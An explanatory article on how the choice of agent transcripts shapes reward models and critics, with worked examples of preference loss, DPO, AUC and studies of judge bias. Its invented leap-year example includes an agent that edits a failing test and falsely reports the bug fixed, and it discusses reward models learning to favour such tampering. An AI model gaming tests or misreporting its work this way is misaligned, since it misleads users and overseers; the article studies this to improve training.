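# Training reward models on AI agent runs: how the choice of transcripts shapes what they learn

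## What agent runs, preference pairs and reward models are

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another AI system. It learns to give higher scores to better output from examples that people or automatic checks have labelled. Developers use the scores to train the other system or to pick the best of several attempts. The technique started with video games and simulated robots and became widely known through ChatGPT. More recently, developers have applied it to AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results before deciding what to do next.

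An agent leaves a long record of every attempt, and only some of these records become training examples. A selection rule is whatever determines which ones do. The rule can be deliberate, as when a developer discards every attempt longer than fifteen steps, or accidental, as when the only labeled attempts are those whose code somebody later merged into a project. In both cases, the rule affects what the reward model learns to score highly.

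### One run, step by step

Coding agents are the easiest case to describe because tests can check their work. The agent starts with a bug report and a copy of the code. Its tools can be very simple. *R2E-Gym* (2025), a collection of training environments for coding agents, gives the model a bash terminal, a file editor and a search tool. The model writes an action, such as a search for the function named in the bug report, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the output. The model sees everything so far when it writes its next action. It opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads an error message and tries again. Eventually it declares that it has finished and writes a closing message to the user.

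Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, write this as a sequence:

(u₁, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, finish)

Here u is a user message, a is an action and o is an observation, the output an action returns. A run (or trajectory) is the whole sequence for one task, including the final result. The transcript is the stored record of the run, and the policy is the model that produces the run.

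A checker then decides whether the run succeeded. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a paper on small models that guide larger coding agents, counts a run as a success only if the new code passes two sets of tests hidden from the agent. One set checks that the reported bug is fixed, and the other checks that code that worked before still works.

Agent runs are long and getting longer. The successful runs collected for *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). A year later, *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model with room for 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the paper's runs, and that it needed room for 128,000 to score more than 99%. Runs with real users also contain several requests, so Wang and colleagues cut them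 into segments, each running from a user request to the agent's declaration that it has finished. Their 38,241 conversations produced 151,837 segments, about four per conversation.

### Four runs of an invented task

Suppose a user reports that a program rejects 29 February as a date, even in leap years. An agent tries to fix the bug four times. The developer counts a run as a success if the project's tests pass at the end, including any tests the agent has changed.

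| Run | What the agent does | Steps | Tests pass? | Closing message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Corrects the leap-year rule | 6 | Yes | Describes the fix accurately |
| B | Changes the failing test so that it expects the rejection | 7 | Yes | Says the bug is fixed |
| C | Rewrites the date code several times | 60 | No | Lists the edits and omits the failing test |
| D | Tries two fixes and undoes both | 14 | No | Says the bug remains and where it probably lies |

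Hidden tests would have shown that B failed, because the program still rejects the date. Without them, passing the tests is only an outcome proxy, a measurable stand-in for success.

A preference pair consists of two runs, or parts of runs, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Under the developer's rule, "A over C" and "B over D" are both correct pairs, but they teach a reward model quite different things. In A over C, the chosen run passes the tests, is much shorter and ends with an accurate message. Any of these features would explain the label, and this pair alone gives a reward model no way to identify which one mattered. In B over D, the chosen run also passes the tests, but the agent tampers with one of them to do it, and its closing message is false. In the rejected run, the agent leaves the tests alone and admits failure. A reward model trained on many pairs like this will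 tend to raise scores for tampering and lower them for candour.

A person who read transcripts B and D would probably mark D as better. But if the developer happens to select only A and C for training, the training data won't include that comparison.

### From pairs to scores

The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives each run a score r, its reward, and assumes that the chance of one run beating another depends only on the difference:

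P(run 1 beats run 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving 0.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points is used to predict who will win. The paper also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

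The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Training adjusts it to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the model currently scores A at 2.0 and C at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that A beats C is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82 and the loss is −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the chance would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training would also push on the score difference about 4.5 times as strongly, because the size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the wrong ordering. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore change it very little.

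Because only the differences between scores matter, their absolute level is arbitrary. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt, here one task, leaves every predicted preference on that task unchanged. If each pair compares two runs of the same task, the data can show that A is better than C, but not whether either is good.

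A verifier, which some researchers call a critic, avoids this problem because it learns from single runs marked as success or failure, so every run with a known outcome is usable. Shum and colleagues have a language model read a whole run and answer YES or NO to whether it solved the task. Training makes the correct word more likely. After training, the score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so a model that gives YES 0.6 and NO 0.2 produces a score of 0.75. However, the label records only the outcome. In the invented task, A and B would both get YES while C and D would both get NO, so the labels would not distinguish a real fix from a weakened test.

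Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The score of a run becomes β × ln(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the policy now assigns to the run, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may drift from the copy. These scores go into the same Bradley-Terry loss. With β = 0.1, suppose training has raised the log-probability of A by 5 and lowered that of C by 5. The difference in score is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, the predicted preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Each update makes the chosen run more likely and the rejected run less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Training on a pair like B over D would therefore directly make the agent more likely to edit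 the test. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summaries and single-turn dialogue, so their good results are little evidence of how it performs on runs of sixty steps.

### Measuring how good the scores are

Suppose a verifier scores the four runs as follows: A 0.9, D 0.6, B 0.5, C 0.2.

AUC is the probability that a random successful run scores above a random failed one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. If passing tests count as success, there are four comparisons: A against C, A against D, B against C and B against D. The verifier gets three right but scores D above B, so the AUC is 0.75. If a reviewer then relabels B as a failure, A is the only success left and scores above the other three, so the AUC rises to 1 even though the verifier has not changed. Testing a reward model therefore depends on the outcome proxy as much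 as training it does.

Calibration error (ECE) measures how well the scores work as probabilities. Runs are grouped by score, and the ECE is the average gap between each group's mean score and its actual success rate, weighted by group size. For example, if five of ten runs score 0.9 and three of them succeed, the gap is 0.3. If the other five score 0.2 and one succeeds, the gap is zero, so the calibration error is 0.15. Dividing all ten scores by ten would not change their order or the AUC, but it would raise the calibration error to 0.345.

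Best-of-N selection uses a reward model and also tests it. An agent attempts a task N times, the reward model selects the run it scores highest, and the test measures how often the selected run is a success. If each run independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one of four runs succeeds 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Real verifiers therefore fall between the 30% expected from a random choice and the 76% a perfect verifier would reach. Pan and colleagues used this method to raise their agent's success rate on a standard set of coding tasks from 20.6% to 32.0%, and Shum and colleagues went from 51.6% to 62.0% with 32 runs per task.

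Best-of-N depends only on which run scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the scores of all runs, including bad and middling ones. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers with similar best-of-N gains, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but AUCs that differed by 0.095. Training went smoothly with the higher-AUC verifier and collapsed with the other. This is a single comparison between small early models, but it is a good reason to report all three measures.

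### From robot clips to agent runs

Reward models were trained on the behaviour of agents before they were used for chatbots. Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy produced runs, people compared clips from them, and a reward model learned from the comparisons and supplied the rewards for training the policy. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work.

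Which clips people compared, and when, already affected the results. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see and kept those on which several reward models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

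Starting in 2019, researchers applied the method to language models, first for tasks such as summarization and then for chat. People now compared complete replies to the same prompt. Lambert notes that the standard setup treats a reply as a single action that has no effect on the next prompt, so there is no longer a long chain of actions and observations.

Researchers later returned to training reward models on agent runs, this time with newer agents. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the training method used for chat models to a console-game character that had to cross an island to one of three launch pads. A fixed rule ranked whole runs: those that reached the preferred pad came first, then those that reached another pad, then those that reached none, with faster runs ranked higher within each group. About 100 comparisons were enough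 for a reward model to predict more than 90% of held-out preferences. However, an optimal player can finish the task in around ten seconds, and the labels contained no human disagreement. Also in 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a verifier on coding runs, and by 2026 Wang and colleagues were training critics on the work of a coding agent with real users.

### Where selection enters

Selection can happen at every stage between the agent's work and the finished reward model:

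1. The developer picks the tasks and the policies. Shum and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 on tasks from four collections.
2. Some transcripts get a label and the rest do not. Wang and colleagues could measure how much of the agent's code survived in the merged version for only 4% of their segments.
3. Somebody settles what makes one run better than another, such as passing tests, surviving code or a reviewer's opinion.
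4. Some runs become pairs and other possible pairs drop out. Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs that people found impossible to compare.
5. The developer trains on whole runs or on pieces. The documentation of imitation, a software library for this kind of training, warns that its random picker of fixed-length pieces underuses the beginnings and ends of runs and never uses runs shorter than one piece. With pieces of ten steps, A and B would vanish from the data and C could supply 51 different pieces.
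6. The final training set has some ratio of successes to failures, and a length limit may exclude the longest runs.
7. The test set is a selection too, with its own tasks, policies and labels.

These choices interact, and settings that each look sensible can together leave a task with no pairs. NVIDIA's *Offline Training (SFT/DPO)*, a tutorial on turning runs into training data, first keeps only successful runs that have a reward of at least 0.7 and between 3 and 15 turns. It then pairs the two remaining runs of each task if their rewards differ by at least 0.1. NVIDIA offers these numbers as examples to adapt. In the invented task, if passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the filter removes C and D. A and B remain, but their rewards are equal, so the minimum gap excludes them and the task yields no pair.

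## How comparing agent runs differs from comparing chat replies

Two chat replies answer the same prompt, and a model wrote every word of both. Two agent runs start from the same task, but the agents soon receive different information, and most of the text in the transcripts comes from tools. The result of a run is also known only at the end, and a transcript takes far longer to read than a reply. These differences affect which preference pairs a developer can collect and what a reward model learns from them.

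### Two runs soon see different things

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs in which coding agents attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. Two runs of the same agent on the same task typically began to differ within the first 1% of their tokens. For one model, the median first difference came at the fifth token. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, moved the median only to the 56th token.

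In one example, the agent had to add a method to the Paginator class of Django, a web framework. The reasoning in two runs was identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, saw more of the code and solved the task.

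Most differences in wording are harmless, so it also helps to look at when the actions differ. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 simple office-style tasks and found that 60% of first differences in tool use fell within the first two steps. However, most of these tasks needed only two or three tool calls, leaving little room for later differences. The timing also depends on the model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), runs had diverged by the second step on 18.8% of tasks across four models, but on 50.5% of tasks for Llama alone.

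After two runs split, step 8 of one and step 8 of the other are responses to different observations, so a rater can't fairly compare them. Searching the whole project may be sensible in one run and pointless in the other, where the agent has already found the bug. A preference between the runs is therefore a judgement on two whole histories, including any luck in what the agent opened first.

### Most of the text comes from tools

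In the transcripts of research-planning agents described in *IdeaTrail* (2026), tool output made up 76.5% of the characters, the agent's reasoning 21.4%, and its visible messages 0.1%. Coding and office agents may have a different mix, but *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool output also made up the largest share of real-world runs of recent models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

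A reward model that reads the whole transcript therefore reads mostly text that the agent did not write. Some of that text is essential for judging the run. In the leap-year task, only the earlier steps of run B show that the agent changed the test, so someone who judged B by its closing message, as they would a chat reply, would get it wrong.

Tool output also contains cues that have little to do with how well the agent worked. If failed runs contain more error messages, a reward model could learn to lower the score whenever an error appears, even when the agent diagnoses it and recovers. Cutting the tool output would remove that cue, but also the evidence against B. Summarising it is risky too, because one wrong character in a file path or identifier can make a later action fail.

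### One result for many steps

A coding run can take tens to hundreds of steps, and the tests usually give a result only at the end. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-TRACE* that this result gives little information about which steps helped. Even successful runs contain repeated file reads, unnecessary test runs and edits that the agent later overwrites.

A preference label on a chat reply applies to a single action, whereas the label "A over C" in the leap-year task covers 66 steps, 6 in A and 60 in C. The label doesn't separate good steps from bad ones within either run, so any excellent debugging in C is still marked as part of the worse run. Some training losses are designed to assign credit to single steps, but then a person or an automated method has to work out which steps deserve it.

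People find it hard to identify the step that caused a run to fail. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for that step in each of more than 1,000 failed runs. Two students annotating the same run picked the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Annotators agree much more often on whether a run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, two annotators agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. The two papers used different runs and annotators, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that labels for whole runs are far more dependable than labels for the decisive step.

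*Failure as a Process* (2026) reported high agreement on finer details. Two annotators traced how errors began and developed in its coding runs. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. However, both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have pulled them towards the same answers.

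### Minutes instead of seconds

Christiano and colleagues' raters could compare two robot clips in seconds, and the 900 comparisons used to teach the robot a backflip took less than an hour. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service run and 30 minutes on each data-analysis run. They were checking errors that a judge had flagged, which is more detailed work than picking a winner. Still, at 20 minutes per run, 900 comparisons of two runs each would take 600 hours.

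Agent runs cost more to label carefully than chat replies. *MAADBench* (2026) reports that one labelling procedure, with a main annotator and four rounds of checking, takes 115 person-minutes and costs about $38 per run. In *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe grading long runs by hand as exhausting and error-prone. In their informal trials, a language model agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with each other, but they call these trials too small to be conclusive.

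Agent runs are expensive to read, so people read only a small part of what agents produce, and the choice of runs affects the result more than it does with chat replies. Suppose a developer can pay for 100 hours of reading. At 40 minutes per pair, that is enough for 150 pairs, or 300 runs. If agents tamper with tests in 1% of runs, a random sample will contain about three examples, which is very little for a reward model to learn from. A sample that favours runs that are short or end cleanly might contain none.

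### Ties and how to break them

Automatic checks are much cheaper than readers, but a check that records only success or failure can't rank two successes or two failures. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) measured how often such ties occur when different systems attempt the same task. The runs came from five groups of benchmarks, including coding, office work, text adventures and simple simulated worlds. On average, success alone left 74.9% of comparisons tied, while three methods that also used progress and speed left about 35% tied.

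Repeated runs of a single agent have the same problem. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. The difference, 37.4%, is the share of tasks with both a success and a failure to pair. For the stronger Devstral-2, in a different setup, that share was 27.1%.

Diaz breaks ties by treating a run as a record of progress from 0 to 1, where 1 is success. For each level of progress R, g(R) is the first step at which the run reached it, or infinity if it never did. The most cautious method, lexicographic return, finds the highest level R* that the two runs reached at different times:

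preference for run 1 = sign(g₂(R*) − g₁(R*))

The result is 1 if run 1 got there first and −1 if run 2 did. A success always beats a failure, because a failed run's time to reach level 1 counts as infinite. If both runs succeed, the faster one wins, and if both fail, the one that got further wins.

Return-paired preference makes the same comparison at every level that either run reached and weights each result by the amount of progress involved:

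preference for run 1 = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × sign(g₂(Rₖ) − g₁(Rₖ))

Suppose finding a bug earns 0.6 and fixing it earns the remaining 0.4. In run X, the agent finds the bug at step 4 and fixes it at step 10. In run Y, it finds the bug at step 6 and fixes it at step 9. Lexicographic return ranks Y higher because it finished first. Return-paired preference gives X 0.6 for finding the bug first and Y 0.4 for fixing it first, so X ranks higher by 0.2.

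The third method, interval-paired preference, compares the time taken between one level and the next. If Y had finished at step 11, return-paired preference would favour X by the full 1. Interval-paired preference would favour X by only 0.2, because Y took five steps from finding the bug to fixing it and X took six.

Many logs contain no measure of partial progress. For the OpenHands Index, a collection of mostly coding runs, Diaz had only the outcome and the number of steps, but ties still fell from 74.56% to 36.77%. With only this information, all three methods rank success above failure and shorter successes above longer ones, but leave two failures tied.

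The extra preferences depend on the value judgement that reaching the same result sooner is better. In the leap-year task, A would rank above B because it took six steps instead of seven. That order is right, but it ignores B's tampering. If the agent in A had spent two more steps checking its fix, B would have ranked higher. Han and colleagues make a similar judgement when they build training data from the shortest successful runs they can find.

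Diaz acknowledges that speed may not matter in every domain, and that the methods work less well when the measured sub-goals are a poor guide to usefulness. The best evidence for the methods comes from simulated worlds where the correct ranking is known. The three methods put 94% to 96% of pairs of agents in the right order there, against 12.8% for ranking by success alone. But Diaz made the weaker agents by adding random actions to a perfect one, and random actions mostly waste time, so the test favours any method that counts steps. Diaz also designed the methods to rank systems, and mentions training only as a possible use. A reward model trained on these preferences could learn to penalise agents for checking their work, which takes extra steps.

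### How well models judge pairs of runs

A developer can ask a language model which run is better instead of using a fixed rule. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of runs by tool-using agents, in which the worse run is often a plausible near miss. The study tested 21 evaluators: general language models acting as judges, models trained to compare two runs, and scalar reward models, which score one run at a time. Pairwise evaluators received each pair in both orders. Guessing would be right half the time.

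| Split | Pairs | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Best evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-turn planning, easy | 109 | 55.28% | 75.00% | Qwen3-4B |
| Multi-turn planning, hard | 73 | 36.23% | 68.77% | Qwen-Plus |
| Single-turn planning, easy | 144 | 55.56% | 84.55% | Qwen-Plus |
| Single-turn planning, hard | 158 | 44.94% | 74.84% | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Recovery from errors | 361 | 49.26% | 75.35% | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) |
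| Safety refusal | 51 | 40.69% | 84.80% | GPT-5 |
| Irrelevant or missing tools | 275 | 50.45% | 75.55% | Gemini 3 Flash |

The general model Qwen-Plus had the best average over the seven splits, at 69.96%. A 70-billion-parameter scalar reward model came close, at 69.21%. GPT-5 was the best evaluator on safety refusal but scored only 45.82% on hard multi-turn planning, which is worse than guessing. On safety refusal, the general judges scored from 40.69% to 84.80%, while the scalar models all scored between 49% and 59%. The safety refusal split has only 51 pairs, so each pair changes a model's score by about two percentage points, yet the split counts as much towards the average as error recovery, which has 361 pairs.

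Some errors may reflect real ambiguity in the pairs. When two people compared a sample of them, their kappa was 0.86 for safety refusal but 0.71 for planning. If both answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on about 86% of pairs, well above the accuracy of most judges on the planning splits. The judges tested are no longer the leading models, so current ones may do better.

Evaluators that are more accurate on Plan-RewardBench also seem to choose better runs in practice. Wang, Hu and colleagues had an agent attempt function-calling tasks four times each and had different evaluators each pick one attempt per task. Picking at random gave a score of 49.32, and always picking the best attempt would have given 61.47. Qwen-Plus reached 55.14, about half of the possible gain. A small Llama judge with 50.67% accuracy on Plan-RewardBench reached 49.41, almost the same as picking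 at random.

#### Why length hurts pairwise judges more

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. It fell most steeply for pairwise judges and more smoothly for scalar models. Wang, Hu and colleagues think this is probably because a pairwise judge reads both runs at once. If each run has 20,000 tokens, a scalar model reads 20,000 at a time and a judge reads 40,000. The judge also has to connect details that may be tens of thousands of tokens apart.

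No run in the benchmark exceeds 30,000 tokens, so only a pair of runs can pass 32,000. The average run is much shorter, between about 1,200 and 6,600 tokens depending on the split, so the collapse was probably measured on few pairs. Pairs of coding runs routinely reach this length. Pan and colleagues' successful runs averaged 19,000 tokens, so a typical pair of them would total 38,000.

The number of turns had a different effect. In runs with 31 or more turns, the judges were right 65.8% of the time and the scalar models 52.0%. In runs with up to five turns, the gap was only 3.4 points. Scalar models may avoid the double reading, but they seem to have more trouble following long interactions.

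Stronger models may largely remove the problem of length. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% accuracy from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, while the much smaller Kev-4B fell from 78.0% to 44.4%. However, the test compared two answers about a long context, not two long runs, and only 17 of its items were in the longest group. Two other models could not process most of the longest items because their limit was 32,000 tokens. If a developer uses such a model to label runs, the data will leave out runs that exceed its limit.

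#### Errors that judges make repeatedly

Wang, Hu and colleagues also read through the judges' mistakes. When no tool was needed, judges often preferred a run with unnecessary tool calls to a short, direct answer. When a tool returned an error, they tended to credit any retry, even an exact repeat of the failed call. When the user changed the request halfway through, weaker judges often preferred the run that completed the original plan.

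In each of these errors, the judge mistakes visible activity for progress. If a judge that makes these errors labels the preference pairs, the chosen runs will contain more needless calls and blind retries, and a reward model will learn to score such runs highly. An agent trained on the reward model's scores could then earn more reward by adding tool calls.

Judges made two further errors on safety. They preferred a refusal that blamed missing tools to one that explained why the request was unacceptable, although the first agent might comply once it has them. They also often overlooked a harmful final step after many helpful ones. A single chat reply has no long series of helpful steps that could hide a violation.

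### What carries over from chat

Several known problems with chat preferences also affect runs. The best known is position bias, in which a judge favours the first or second answer it reads, regardless of content. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that judges were right on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where the order changed their answer, compared with 60% to 69% of the others.

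Results for runs are more encouraging, but the test was easier. Podivilov and colleagues had a judge compare coding runs in both orders and found only a small average advantage for either position. The judge had already received a separate review of each run, which gave it something more stable to compare than two raw transcripts. An average can also hide reversals that cancel each other out. A common precaution is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and keep only the pairs where it prefers the same run both times. This doubles the reading and also changes the selection of pairs, probably by removing many of the closest ones.

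Length bias is less predictable in runs than in chat. In chat data, the longer reply is chosen more often than it should be, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, and reward models learn to treat length as quality. Some newer reward models have the opposite fault and penalise length, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). With runs, the labels can cause either bias. A judge that rewards effort will favour long runs. Diaz's tie-breaking favours short ones, and so will outcome labels if failing agents tend to keep trying until they run out of steps. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes testing for length bias directly by adding useless steps to a good run and counting how often the judge prefers the padded version.

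Raters also disagree about runs, as they do about chat replies, and the disagreement is sometimes systematic. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both judge a set of coding runs that the two models had produced. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred the run from its own model family, and in 5% each preferred the other's. Half of this bias toward their own family came from judgements of how pleasant the agent was to work with, the most subjective of the five criteria. Both judges still preferred GPT-5.5 on average, so the choice of judge mainly affected close pairs.

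## Choosing where the runs come from: benchmarks, real use and different models

A developer can collect runs for training a reward model by having agents attempt benchmark tasks or by recording agents as people use them for their own work. The developer also chooses which models act as the agent. These choices affect where the reward model will be useful, because one that works well on one kind of run can do worse than guessing on another.

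### Benchmark runs and deployed runs

SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, takes its tasks from problems reported in open-source projects. Each task has a single request, and a run succeeds if it passes the task's tests. Developers can run an agent on the same task as often as they need and collect both successes and failures. Real users usually make a request only once, so there is no second run to compare with the first. They also add requirements and corrections as they go, and they rarely record whether they were happy with the result.

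Benchmarks also contain a different mix of work from real use. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 20,000 sessions with coding agents from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. A language model labelled the requests and 1,531 SWE-bench tasks by type. Fixing bugs accounted for 67.4% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 13.8% of the real requests, excluding the roughly half of coding sessions that had no task-type label. All the SWE-bench tasks were programming, compared with 53.1% of the real requests. People also asked agents to find information or carry out other tasks.

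To measure the whole difference, Shi and colleagues used total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵥ − qᵥ|

Here pᵥ and qᵥ are the shares of task type v in the two sets. For detailed task types, the distance between SWE-bench and real requests was 0.79, so 79% of the SWE-bench tasks would have to change type for the two mixes to match.

Real sessions also involve far more conversation than a benchmark run with one request, where the user never responds to the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions from public code repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts, or about 13 per session. In half of all turns, users pushed back by correcting the agent, interrupting it or reporting a failure.

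Such sessions are hard to label. Only 59% of the agents' code survived into the users' commits (saved sets of changes), and in 25% of sessions people wrote all the code themselves. The agent may still have helped them by finding a bug or explaining a file, but a label based on surviving code would not count that help.

Wang and colleagues worked with sessions from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Of their 151,837 segments, 5,349 are labeled for how much of the agent's code survived and 9,750 for whether the project accepted the change. To assign the survival labels, their software searched the tool output for evidence that the agent had made a commit, then checked how much of that commit remained in the final change. It skipped ambiguous cases. This keeps wrong labels out, but probably leaves most work that users committed by hand without a survival label.

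### People and tasks missing from the logs

A company can't train on every run in its logs. Anthropic's *Data policies* for Claude Code, its coding agent, allow training on sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user's setting permits it. Anthropic does not train generative models on code or prompts sent under its commercial terms unless the customer has chosen to provide them for that purpose. Those terms cover Team and Enterprise plans, government customers and developers who use the model through the API or another company's platform. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* also excludes Claude for Education from the consumer rules.

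Conversations flagged for safety review follow a different rule. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use them to train models for its Safeguards team. A reward model for detecting misuse could therefore be trained on sessions that are excluded from a general reward model's training data.

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained AI models on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless the user opts out. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reported that Business and Enterprise plans are exempt, as are students and teachers with free Pro accounts. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* adds that earlier opt-outs remain in force.

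Employers can keep more data out of training. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires staff to use a Business or Enterprise licence when using Copilot on university code, unless they disable training on a personal plan and get written approval first. If staff follow the rule, none of that code reaches GitHub's training data.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 segments, 600 of them under commercial terms that rule out training. Half of the other 400 belong to users who allow training. If 4% of those 200 have a label for surviving code, as in the OpenHands data, the developer has eight labelled segments. All eight come from personal accounts and involve work that reached a project somebody could track. They would be a poor guide to work on a bank's private code, for example.

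Work that people never give to an agent is harder to account for, because it leaves no record. If developers keep security-critical changes for themselves, the logs contain no failed attempts at those changes, and a reward model trained on the logs has no examples of such failures to learn from. Users may also stop making requests that tend to go badly, which would raise the recorded success rate even if the agent had not improved. Benchmarks, however, can include tasks that nobody would yet trust an agent to do in real use.

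### Testing benchmark-trained critics on real work

Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic trained on benchmark runs could judge runs from real use. They set aside 1,547 segments from real use for testing and kept 150,290 for training. Their benchmark data were 4,238 runs on SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks with tests. Every critic started from the same four-billion-parameter language model.

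One group of critics learned only from the SWE-Gym runs. The rest learned from the real segments, apparently with the SWE-Gym runs added. Some of these predicted only success, while others also predicted 24 features that a language model had labelled in each segment, such as insufficient testing.

The critics then scored the real test segments and new benchmark runs. For the benchmark runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified four times. For best-of-8, each critic picked one of the eight runs on each of the 148 tasks that had both a success and a failure. The table shows critics trained on surviving code and the benchmark-only critic.

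| Critic | AUC on real outcomes | AUC on SWE-bench | Best-of-8 success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark runs only | 0.45 | 0.59 | 45.6% |
| Real data, success only | 0.65 | 0.62 | 63.6% |
| Real data with features, all code must survive | 0.69 | 0.62 | 73.8% |
| Real data with features, at least half must survive | 0.54 | 0.66 | 72.1% |
| Real data with features, predicts the surviving fraction | 0.51 | 0.62 | 45.6% |
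| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The benchmark-only critic had an AUC of 0.48 when predicting whether the project accepted the change. With 1,000 to 1,500 test segments, chance alone typically moves an AUC near 0.5 by about 0.02, so 0.48 is no different from guessing and 0.45 is slightly worse.

The result on SWE-bench is more surprising because these runs resemble the critic's training data. The critic's AUC was above 0.5, yet its best-of-8 picks did 12.3 percentage points worse than random picks. This can happen because AUC also compares runs from different tasks. Suppose an easy task has three successes and one failure, and a hard task has one success and three failures. A critic scores every run of the easy task above every run of the hard one, but ranks failures above successes within each task. It gets 9 of the 16 comparisons between a success and a failure right, for an AUC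 of 0.56, but its top pick on each task is a failure.

Training on real data did not guarantee good picks either. The critic that predicted the surviving fraction had the same best-of-8 result as the benchmark-only critic, and its AUC on real outcomes was close to chance.

### The same critics on two agent models

Wang and colleagues also reported the results for each agent model separately. The figures below are percentage points above or below a random choice.

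| Critic | Sonnet 4.5, best-of-4 | Opus 4.5, best-of-4 | Both models, best-of-8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Real data, success only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Features, all code must survive | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Features, at least half must survive | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Features, surviving fraction | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

The success-only critic was the best of the five on Sonnet but did worse than random on Opus. Wang and colleagues conclude that, with so few outcome labels, this critic had learned cues specific to one model. Adding the features made the critics more consistent, although one of the three still lost 1.2 points on Opus.

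The last column is harder to interpret. The surviving-fraction critic was slightly better than random on each model alone but far worse on the two together. In the combined set, a critic also has to choose between Sonnet and Opus runs, and this one probably favoured the model that did worse on these tasks.

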